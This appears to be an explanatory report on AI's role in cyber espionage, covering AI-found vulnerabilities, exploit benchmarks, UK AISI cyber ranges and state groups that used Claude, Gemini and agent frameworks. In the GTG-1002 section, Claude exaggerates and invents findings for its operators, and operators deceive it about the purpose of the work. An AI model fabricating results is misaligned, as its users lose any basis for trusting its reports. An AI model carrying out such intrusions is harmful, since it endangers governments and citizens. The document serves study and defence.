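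Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends reports, without human review, to open-source projects that sign up for them. In November, it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

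An Anthropic researcher had already used the same service, OSS Scanner, to find a much worse flaw in curl. The project brought a release forward in October because of it, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could have run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it, though Stenberg thinks a crash would have been much more likely. He still ranks it among the worst flaws curl has had in a long time.

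Stenberg reports that the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by late November. Only 14 involved mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of vulnerability reports that curl received in recent months. Reports of invented flaws are now "practically gone", but so many reports are worth reading that the maintainers are close to exhaustion. Anthropic sees the same improvement elsewhere, and cites a message on a Linux kernel mailing list as an example of maintainers now receiving high-quality reports.

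### Real bugs, uncertain danger

Outside firms accepted 94 percent of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic, while curl's maintainers accepted 11 percent of the vulnerabilities that OSS Scanner reported. The rates differ partly because the reviewers were answering different questions.

| Findings | Who checked them | Real problem in the code | Danger confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,752 rated high or critical, open-source projects, May | Outside firms, a few by Anthropic | 1,587 (91%) | 1,094 high or critical (62%) |
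| 5 from Mythos Preview, curl, May | curl's maintainers | 2 | 1 vulnerability |
| 45 from OSS Scanner, curl, November | curl's maintainers | 41 (91%) | 5 vulnerabilities (11%) |

In both larger samples, about nine in ten findings identified a real problem in the code. The models are much less reliable at judging whether a problem matters. Stenberg writes that they are still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, but adds that human reporters are too.

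Different definitions widen the gap. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as a true positive even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer won't fix it, perhaps because an attacker normally couldn't reach the faulty code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact. curl, by contrast, has recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability because many AI reports depend on combinations of settings that nobody uses.

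Curl's 11 percent is not a reliable guide to software in general. Fuzzers and human auditors have worked on curl for years, so the remaining flaws are mostly minor, and the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low. Harmless findings are also a bigger nuisance to maintainers than to attackers, because a maintainer has to read every report, while an attacker can discard whatever doesn't lead to a working exploit.

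Outsiders have had difficulty checking Anthropic's totals. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that there was "something fishy about the data" and that the company was asking people to trust it without details. VulnCheck, a vulnerability research company, noticed that Anthropic's public list contained only 27 fixed flaws, although the company had claimed 88 published advisories. The list also omitted a flaw that Anthropic had named in its April announcement. It has since grown much longer and now includes that flaw.

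Anthropic addresses the problem by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full description. Once the description is published, anyone can compute the code again, and it will match only if the text hasn't changed. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or serious. Readers can't judge that until they see the description. Anthropic also had to lower three of its totals in November, mainly because many of its reported findings duplicated others it had reported.

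### HAWK

A programmer can fix a mistake in a program, but some flaws are in the mathematics that programs rely on. HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate to become a US standard. Digital signatures prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK had already survived two years of expert review.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength reduces that work by far more than half. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

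HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Their withdrawal is stronger evidence that the flaw was serious than any severity rating, since they had every reason to defend the scheme. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no one at risk. If HAWK had become a standard before the attack was found, every correct implementation would have had the same weakness, and users would have had to replace the scheme itself.

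### Which models, and how much skill?

Much of this work does not require Mythos Preview. Mozilla found serious bugs with publicly available models. When Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same process, the models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but tended to stop before establishing whether an attacker could exploit them. Mythos Preview's advantage therefore seems to have been larger in exploitation than in discovery.

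These comparisons don't settle whether open-weight models, which no AI company monitors, could do the same. Cloudflare doesn't name the other models it tried, and curl's results come from companies' own tools rather than from models that curl's maintainers ran.

People may need very little skill to find unknown flaws with AI. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a flaw in a WordPress plugin, an add-on for websites, with two free AI models and six hours of work. The plugin had more than 40,000 active installations, and the flaw could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. Otto reported it to a third party, which confirmed it within 24 hours.

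Otto deliberately chose a moderately complex plugin and avoided heavily examined software such as Linux. He couldn't program, but he knew how the security industry works. The flaw he found requires tricking an administrator, so it is much less useful than one that lets an intruder in directly. His experiment is good evidence that beginners can find real flaws in ordinary software, but it provides little evidence about the software that states most want to break into.

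Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a flaw that would let an attacker run code on another machine, and had a working exploit by morning.

The maker of a ministry's VPN appliance usually keeps the source code secret, which makes it harder for a spy to find a way in. Most of the results that outsiders can check come from open-source software, where the model can read all the code. Anthropic has also used Mythos Preview on closed-source programs, but has published much less about the results. Spies who have stolen a maker's source code could give a model the same code that the maker's own developers read.

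## How far can AI agents carry an attack in tests?

A spy who finds a flaw in a ministry's VPN appliance still has to write an exploit for it and then get from that device to the computers that hold the ministry's email. A model may be good at one of these jobs and poor at another, so researchers test each job separately. They test exploit writing mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule, and whole intrusions with simulated networks.

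### From a flaw to a working exploit

*CyberGym* (2025), the benchmark on which models improved so quickly, mainly measures whether an agent can reproduce a flaw by finding an input that triggers it. It uses 1,507 real flaws from 188 projects, and LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 83.1 percent. The benchmark doesn't test exploitation. Triggering a flaw often only crashes the program, and an attacker who wants to spy has to turn that crash into control. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a newer version built from 920 flaws, also covers discovery and patching.

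*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested that step with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has one attempt and two hours to build an exploit that runs code with powers it shouldn't have. To prove success, it must submit a secret value that it could not otherwise read. Another model then checks that the agent used the intended flaw and not an easier one nearby. The flaws come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, which runs the code in web pages for Google's Chrome browser.

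In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues switched off standard protections, such as placing a program's data at unpredictable addresses. They then switched the protections on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved:

| Model | Exploits, protections off | Exploits, protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
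| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The best model solved only 17 percent of the tasks, and the protections stopped most of its exploits. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Across all the experiments, including longer runs, at least one model succeeded on 239 tasks.

The scoring rule also excludes some successes. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but the reviewing model rejected many of these because the agent had used a flaw other than the intended one, sometimes after deciding that the intended one was useless. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the totals before review are arguably the better measure of danger, although agents may have known some of the other flaws from training data.

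GPT-5.5's 898 attempts cost about $35 each on average, or about $260 for each of the 120 successful exploits when failed attempts are included. RAND found that people took a median of 22 days to develop an exploit, which suggests that human work costs much more. But RAND studied zero-days that researchers had chosen to keep, so the comparison is only rough.

Extra time helped Mythos Preview, the stronger model, much more than it helped Claude Opus 4.6. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well past two hours.

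A second benchmark, ExploitBench, uses only V8 and ranks what an agent achieves on a scale of increasingly harmful objectives. Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* reports that Mythos Preview ran code of its choice through 18 different bugs and GPT-5.5 through one. The two models were much closer on V8 in ExploitGym, with 38 successes for Mythos Preview and 27 for GPT-5.5, but with protections on, the scores were 17 and 3. ExploitBench also has protections on, which probably explains why its gap is so wide.

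These models date from spring 2026, and newer ones do better. The security company Irregular runs a test called FrontierCyber on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on challenges labelled easy, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

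### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range is a group of virtual computers set up like an organisation's network, where people or AI agents can carry out an attack without harming anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built one called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder. The agent starts inside the network without passwords and has to steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

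A long attack is harder than any of its steps because each step adds another chance to fail. An agent that got each of 32 steps right 95 percent of the time and could not retry would finish 19 percent of its runs (0.95³²). At 98 percent per step, it would finish 52 percent. A modest improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden leap in the completion rate on a cyber range.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on single tasks but then fail to put them in sequence or to recover from their own errors. Single-task scores would therefore seem to overestimate what models can do in a real operation, though Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. This weakness is shrinking. Average success on Irregular's multi-step scenarios rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

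AI models first completed The Last Ones in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 finished two of ten attempts.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. By then AISI put GPT-5.5 at three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 26 to 88 percent for six successes in ten attempts, and about 7 to 65 percent for three.

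AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that Volt Typhoon was apparently preparing to disrupt. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial machinery. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 also failed. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts.

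AISI gave the agents up to 100 million tokens per run. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost of a run. The agents completed more steps with larger budgets, and AISI expects they would have improved further with more than 100 million tokens. Recent models gained the most from a larger budget, which is consistent with what Wang and colleagues found when they allowed more time for writing exploits.

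AISI measures the trend with a separate set of shorter tasks. It estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80 percent success, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

The models also nearly reached the test's upper limit. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task they can complete. The exact doubling time is uncertain because only six tasks last eight hours or more, and AISI timed people on few of them.

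### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate networks for offices, administration and research. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI planted no route for the agent to find. It told the agent only to gain administrative control of the research network's Windows systems.

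AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
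| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs put the true success rate in that setting above about 74 percent, at the same confidence level as before, so luck is not a plausible explanation this time. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so we don't know whether the latest Claude or Gemini models would do as well.

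GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through the UK's hardest cyber test took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Even the higher sum is trivial for a government. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

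Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models worked out their own methods, forming hypotheses about the network's services, running experiments and building or repairing tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. It considers the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both models have reached "Critical", the top level on the company's scale of cyber risk. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either produce working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability.

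A misconfigured router made the range easier than AISI intended. It let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords, so the test in effect began after the break-in. In the next version, AISI plans to test the break-in and the later stages separately, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

### Would anyone have noticed?

None of these ranges measured whether the agent stayed hidden. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders and did not penalize agents for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI monitored and responded to alerts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) therefore notes that the result does not show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access.

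An agent can fail repeatedly in an unwatched range without being caught, which affects how we should interpret the gains from larger budgets. Suppose that in a real network each action had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an alert that someone followed up. The chance of being noticed would be about 10 percent after 100 actions, 63 percent after 1,000 and 95 percent after 3,000. More attempts would increase the agent's chances of both reaching its goal and getting caught. An agent might use a larger budget for planning instead, so the larger budget could help or hurt it overall, and AISI's results don't show which.

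In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker against test networks with and without AI agents that secured the machines, looked for intruders and responded. With the best defensive set-up, the attacker's success fell from 100 percent to zero in two scenarios, one with 6 machines and one with 30. In a military intelligence scenario, it fell from all 16 machines to none. Defence was less effective in a simulated business network, where the attacker took control of 45 percent fewer machines and needed about three times as long when Claude Opus 4.6 was defending.

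The defenders both secured and monitored the machines, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from noticing the attacker and how much from removing the weaknesses. In the 6-machine and 30-machine scenarios, the defenders also had to hold out for only an hour, whereas GPT-6 Astra sometimes took days in Zero Energy.

On the business network, a smaller defending model, alias2-mini, detected the intrusion ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did. But it failed to change the passwords and locked itself out of the system, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, so they had no reason to exaggerate this failure.

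AISI came closest to measuring whether AI agents can stay undetected when it had them attack a copy of its own research platform that had the same detection systems as the original. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes agents that started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data they weren't allowed to see. They found serious flaws that AISI's engineers had missed, and one model combined five steps into a route to other users' data for under £150.

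A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agents' activity. A more advanced monitoring system flagged some of their aggressive behaviour as anomalous, including repeated attempts to use credentials and unexpected traffic. AISI doesn't give a detection rate or say whether the agents were told to be discreet. The exercise had no real users, whose ordinary activity might have made the agents harder to pick out. Still, it suggests that an organisation with only basic alerts could miss such an intrusion entirely, while one with more advanced monitoring would have some warning.

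The tests are also much shorter than espionage operations. A run ends when the agent reaches its goal, typically within a day or two, while the espionage cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 had lasted a median of 122 days. No range result shows whether an agent can keep its access through months of updates, password changes and checks by administrators. The tests are more informative about quick thefts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours is much shorter than the nine days that intrusions had typically lasted when Mandiant's clients discovered them themselves, so an agent that worked at that speed in a real network might leave before anyone noticed it.

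RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that, in testing, one model used progress another model had already made against the same target. In a real network, this could mix the traces of two attackers and make attribution harder. RAND, too, wants tests to include active defenders.

Gaps in test coverage predate the current models. In March 2025, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues criticized existing evaluations in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, saying they were ad hoc and lacked a systematic analysis of the phases of an attack. Testers have since covered the middle phases well, but they still rarely measure concealment or long-term access.

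### How ranges differ from real networks

Zero Energy was probably easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Besides the head start and the lack of a security team, its machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later. AISI had also switched off some Windows protections that didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. In ExploitGym, for comparison, protections stopped 71 percent of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82 percent of GPT-5.5's.

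Zero Energy was a small network, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. The effect of network size is less obvious, because a larger network takes longer to search and has more places where an intruder can get lost, but it also has more ways in, including employees who give away their passwords. Zorz notes that most organisations rely on cloud services, so a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual.

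Other features of the tests held the models back. The models had no internet access and no human guidance, but a state's operators could give their agents both. Thesis9 reports that AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks better supporting software or a larger budget could improve them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

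*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) and the NCSC, cautions that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real conditions. The few tests on real systems suggest that the agents' skills carry over, at least in part. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an experiment on a university network of 8,000 machines in which a team of AI agents outperformed nine of ten human testers. AISI's agents found their five-step route in a platform that engineers had built for daily use, with no planted flaws. The owners had agreed to both tests, so neither shows what happens when defenders believe they are under attack.

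The exploit tests and AISI's Zero Energy runs also had the models' safeguards switched off. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt to write an exploit, 88 percent of them before the agent had used any tools. A state hacker with an ordinary account would therefore probably get much less from these models than the scores suggest. Someone running an open-weight model doesn't face a company's filters, but the only such model in ExploitGym, GLM-5.1, produced just four exploits, and none worked with standard protections on.

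## What have states been seen doing with AI?

Unlike in AISI's tests, state hackers' victims may be watching for them, and the company behind the model may close their account. Almost everything public about their use of AI comes from companies that sell AI or security services, and each sees only part of an operation. Google, for instance, can read what a hacker asks Gemini but often can't see what the hacker does next.

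### Research, translation and code

Most of the known use is routine. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly described five hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used them to look things up, translate texts, draft deceptive messages and fix scripts. Microsoft had not seen a significant attack that used the models.

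Two years later, Google's findings were similar, though the hackers had become much busier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, covers the last quarter of 2025. Hackers linked to the same four countries were using Gemini at every stage of an attack, but Google had not seen any of them achieve "breakthrough capabilities", meaning abilities that would fundamentally change the threat.

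Google's analysts named several of the groups. Security companies use labels beginning with "APT" (advanced persistent threat) for established groups, many of them state-linked, and "UNC" (uncategorised) for activity they have not yet classified. APT42, which Google ties to the Iranian government, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked what fake persona might get the target to reply. The group also used Gemini to translate, look up official email addresses and debug malware.

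North Korea's UNC2970, whose members pose as corporate recruiters, used AI to look up job roles and salaries at defence and security companies. Google concedes that this is hard to tell apart from what a real recruiter does. DiMolfetta reported in November that North Korean hackers were still using AI to impersonate recruiters. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also lists analysing stolen information among the uses Google had seen.

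The Chinese groups had more varied interests. Temp.HEX collected details about individuals in Pakistan and about separatist organisations in several countries. APT31 used Gemini to analyse possible weaknesses of specific targets in the United States and plan how to test them. UNC795 asked Gemini for help with its code several days a week, and Gemini refused the requests that broke Google's rules.

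It is hard to tell how much AI helped these groups. Google Threat Intelligence Group does not report what they stole, or whether they would have managed without AI. Its evidence linking their AI use to real attacks is often a matter of timing. For example, Temp.HEX added targets in Pakistan to a campaign shortly after asking AI about similar ones. This suggests a link, but a group interested in Pakistan might have attacked them anyway.

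Google Threat Intelligence Group's second report of the year, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), describes more cases of hackers using AI for programming. APT27, a China-linked group, used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network for hiding where its attacks come from. Hackers with suspected links to Russia attacked Ukrainian organisations with two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that contained code written by a language model. According to the report, attackers still most often use AI as everyone else does, to research things and solve technical problems.

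Malware that uses AI doesn't necessarily come from a state. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase" in which attackers used malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. But Google couldn't link one such program, HONESTCUE, to any known group. Its analysts suspected that a single developer or a small team with modest skills was still testing the idea.

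By September 2026, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, had told reporters in a statement published by Cybersecurity Dive, "We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity." If he is right, knowing that a state's hackers use AI is no longer very informative, and it is more useful to ask which tasks they use it for.

### Looking for flaws

The May report from Google Threat Intelligence Group found that groups linked to China and North Korea were particularly interested in using AI for vulnerability research. APT45, a North Korean group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly known flaws and check whether existing exploits for them worked.

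This work concerns n-days, which don't give North Korea a way into fully updated systems but could still be valuable because many organisations take weeks or months to install a patch. A group with tested exploits for hundreds of products is also more likely to have one that works against its next victim. Google thinks managing such a large collection would be impractical without AI.

Other groups in the report looked for unknown flaws. UNC2814 asked Gemini to find them in router software and a file-transfer system. Some hackers also experimented with giving a model a collection of more than 85,000 past flaws so it could learn what to look for. Google does not say that either effort produced a zero-day, and the only AI-built zero-day exploit in its report belonged to criminals.

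Anthropic has since described a group, GTG-10007, that apparently got further (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, September 2026). Its members speak Chinese and probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. They had Claude search for flaws around the clock, including while they were away from their computers. One search of network appliance software yielded more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month.

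The group worked from the finished software that customers install, which is fairly close to how the invented spies searched the fisheries ministry's VPN appliance. It is unclear how many of the dozen flaws would have worked. Anthropic calls them possible findings, and the experience of curl's maintainers suggests that many reported flaws turn out to be harmless.

Some of the group's other finds are better supported. The operators confirmed in their own laboratory several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and they had working exploits for several families of network and security appliances. They then tried to exploit appliances belonging to governments in several countries. Anthropic doesn't report whether any attempts succeeded.

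The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's systems, and retrieved citizens' names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

It is unclear who the group was working for. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, but its account of the case names no sponsor. The group also ran AI agents that gathered public material on subjects such as military doctrine, which fits a state's intelligence priorities. Two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. When the operators broke into systems themselves instead of leaving it to their agents, all the victims were in China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation.

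CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the whole flaw-finding effort to "two Chinese undergraduates", although Anthropic identified only two of the operators as students. The group might have been contractors, since the agencies that investigated Salt Typhoon found that China's intelligence services buy from private companies. It might also have been students building a stock of exploits to sell or to show an employer.

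### GTG-1002

The best-known case of a state using AI agents became public ten months earlier. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002.

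The group's operators chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. The agents then surveyed the victims' networks, looked for weaknesses, exploited them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. They also kept detailed notes so another operator could take over. People decided when to move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take.

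Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example it gives, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the compromised system, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked on a victim's database for two to six hours, and a person worked for five to twenty minutes. If the longer tasks also took people longer, people contributed about 3 to 5 percent of the working time in these examples.

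The percentages depend on what one counts, though. They seem to leave out the time people spent building the system that directed the agents, which may have been considerable. They also count all work equally, although people kept the decisions that mattered most if something went wrong. A manager who takes five minutes to approve a purchase after a clerk has spent a day comparing prices makes the decision while doing about 1 percent of the work.

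The campaign had roughly 30 targets, and Anthropic confirmed intrusions at "a handful", including government agencies and major technology companies. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

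Anthropic does not mention any zero-days. The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools of the kind that security testers use, and wrote its own code to connect them. AI mainly supplied labour. A human team could have attacked each victim in the same way, but it would have needed many more people to attack 30 organisations at once.

Anthropic investigated for ten days, closed the group's accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations. Closing the accounts would not have ended every intrusion, because the group had apparently given other teams its access to some victims for longer operations. Those teams may not have needed Claude, and we don't know how long they kept their access.

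The main criticism of Anthropic's account is that outsiders can check very little of it. The company named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses and malware fingerprints, that other investigators can use to search their own records for the same intruder. It may have had good reasons, since victims often insist on confidentiality. But without these details, no other security company could confirm the campaign from the published report or judge whether the group really worked for China.

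The attribution is the least supported part. Anthropic's short announcement expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but the full report gives neither a confidence level nor reasons for the attribution. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic called the same campaign "suspected state-sponsored". Anthropic may not have meant anything by the change, but readers can't tell whether it had become less sure.

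Anthropic also has an interest in how people understand the case. A story in which its model does the work of a team of hackers advertises the model's abilities, and the company uses the campaign to argue that defenders need Claude too. But a company that only wanted to advertise probably wouldn't have volunteered that its product had broken into government agencies and made up some of its findings. I trust the basic facts more than the percentages.

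### A Russian campaign against Ukraine

Anthropic gave much more detail about GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation it disclosed in September 2026, and this time it published indicators. The operation mainly targeted Ukraine, European governments and militaries, and makers of military drones.

Anthropic found that the hackers used AI at every stage of the operation. They used it to research targets, build and run the systems that sent deceptive emails, carry out parts of the intrusions and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI workflows also checked whether security products had recognised the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it. The hackers stepped in mostly to improve the workflows.

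The hackers copied mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. They exported the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components, and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, which they spent several days taking apart. They broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

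A state service with enough staff could have done all of this without AI, and Russian services did comparable things before they had it. Anthropic judges that AI made the operation faster and broader. That is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can observe how the same group would have done against the same targets without Claude.

Anthropic counts more than 20 organisations targeted by the campaign, including some that appeared only in the hackers' planning or scouting. The number of actual victims could therefore be much lower, although CyberScoop writes that the campaign "hit" more than 20.

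Anthropic describes one operator as a Russian speaker whose methods and targets are consistent with Russian state espionage. It says its own conclusions are consistent with public reports linking the operation to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Anthropic does not say outright that the SVR was responsible, and it gives no confidence level. But the choice of targets strongly supports the attribution, because few criminals would have much use for the correspondence of Ukrainian diplomats or the parts list of a drone camera.

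### Agents in Asia

Several companies have described AI agents attacking governments and businesses in Asia. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a suspected China-linked attacker had used agents against a Japanese technology firm and a well-known East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents scouted the targets and checked them for weaknesses with little supervision. Google doesn't say whether the agents got in.

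Dream, an Israeli security company, analysed an attack on a Taiwanese government network and suspected hackers linked to China. The attack was apparently the one that Taiwan announced in August. Security Arsenal's *China-Linked APT Deploys 8 Autonomous AI Agents Against Taiwan Government Network* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Financial Times, says eight AI agents worked for four days at the start of July, stole data and took over accounts.

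Security Arsenal describes this as apparently the first attack on a government to be fully autonomous from start to finish, but it also reports "minimal human oversight", which implies there was some. Claims to be first are common. Anthropic made one in 2025 about GTG-1002, for attacks carried out largely without people, and Google made another in November 2026 about the Russian-speaking operators whose system ran unattended. All three claims can be true because the companies used different criteria.

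Another company, Hunt.io, found that Chinese-speaking hackers had connected commercial AI models to live espionage operations. According to Security Arsenal's *China-Linked AI Agent Campaign Hits Government Targets in Asia* (2026), the targets included Indonesia's foreign ministry and the archives of the Kuomintang, a Taiwanese political party. It was the second such operation Hunt.io had identified.

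States are also building their own systems. Cybersecurity Dive reported in September that a China-linked espionage group that has attacked governments before had made an AI-assisted tool that automates both the break-in and the steps after it. In November, according to Otto, Google again mentioned a China-linked group that was building an automated framework, probably for espionage. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes this as a general move from simple prompting to more autonomous use, among criminals as well as spies.

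### Cairn and the universities

Amazon's investigation of an attack on East Asian universities is unusually informative because its analysts could read both the operator's instructions and the agents' output on a server the operator had left open. Unlike most reports on AI-run attacks, Amazon's describes what failed as well as what worked.

The operator used Cairn, an open-source system that coordinates several AI agents toward a goal stated in plain language. Its makers intended it for research and defenders. Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026) reports that the activity began on 8 September 2026 and lasted about 48 hours. The operator gave the agents a list of internet addresses belonging to East Asian universities outside mainland China and told them to gain control of a machine, and the agents chose the steps.

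States' attempts to hack with AI often failed. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, describes one attempt that failed after 16 hours and 148 actions. In another, the AI agents spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations without success.

The agents got in through MONAI Label, an open-source program for marking up medical images. They found a flaw in it that let them write files to the university's server. This took them about 11 minutes, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026).

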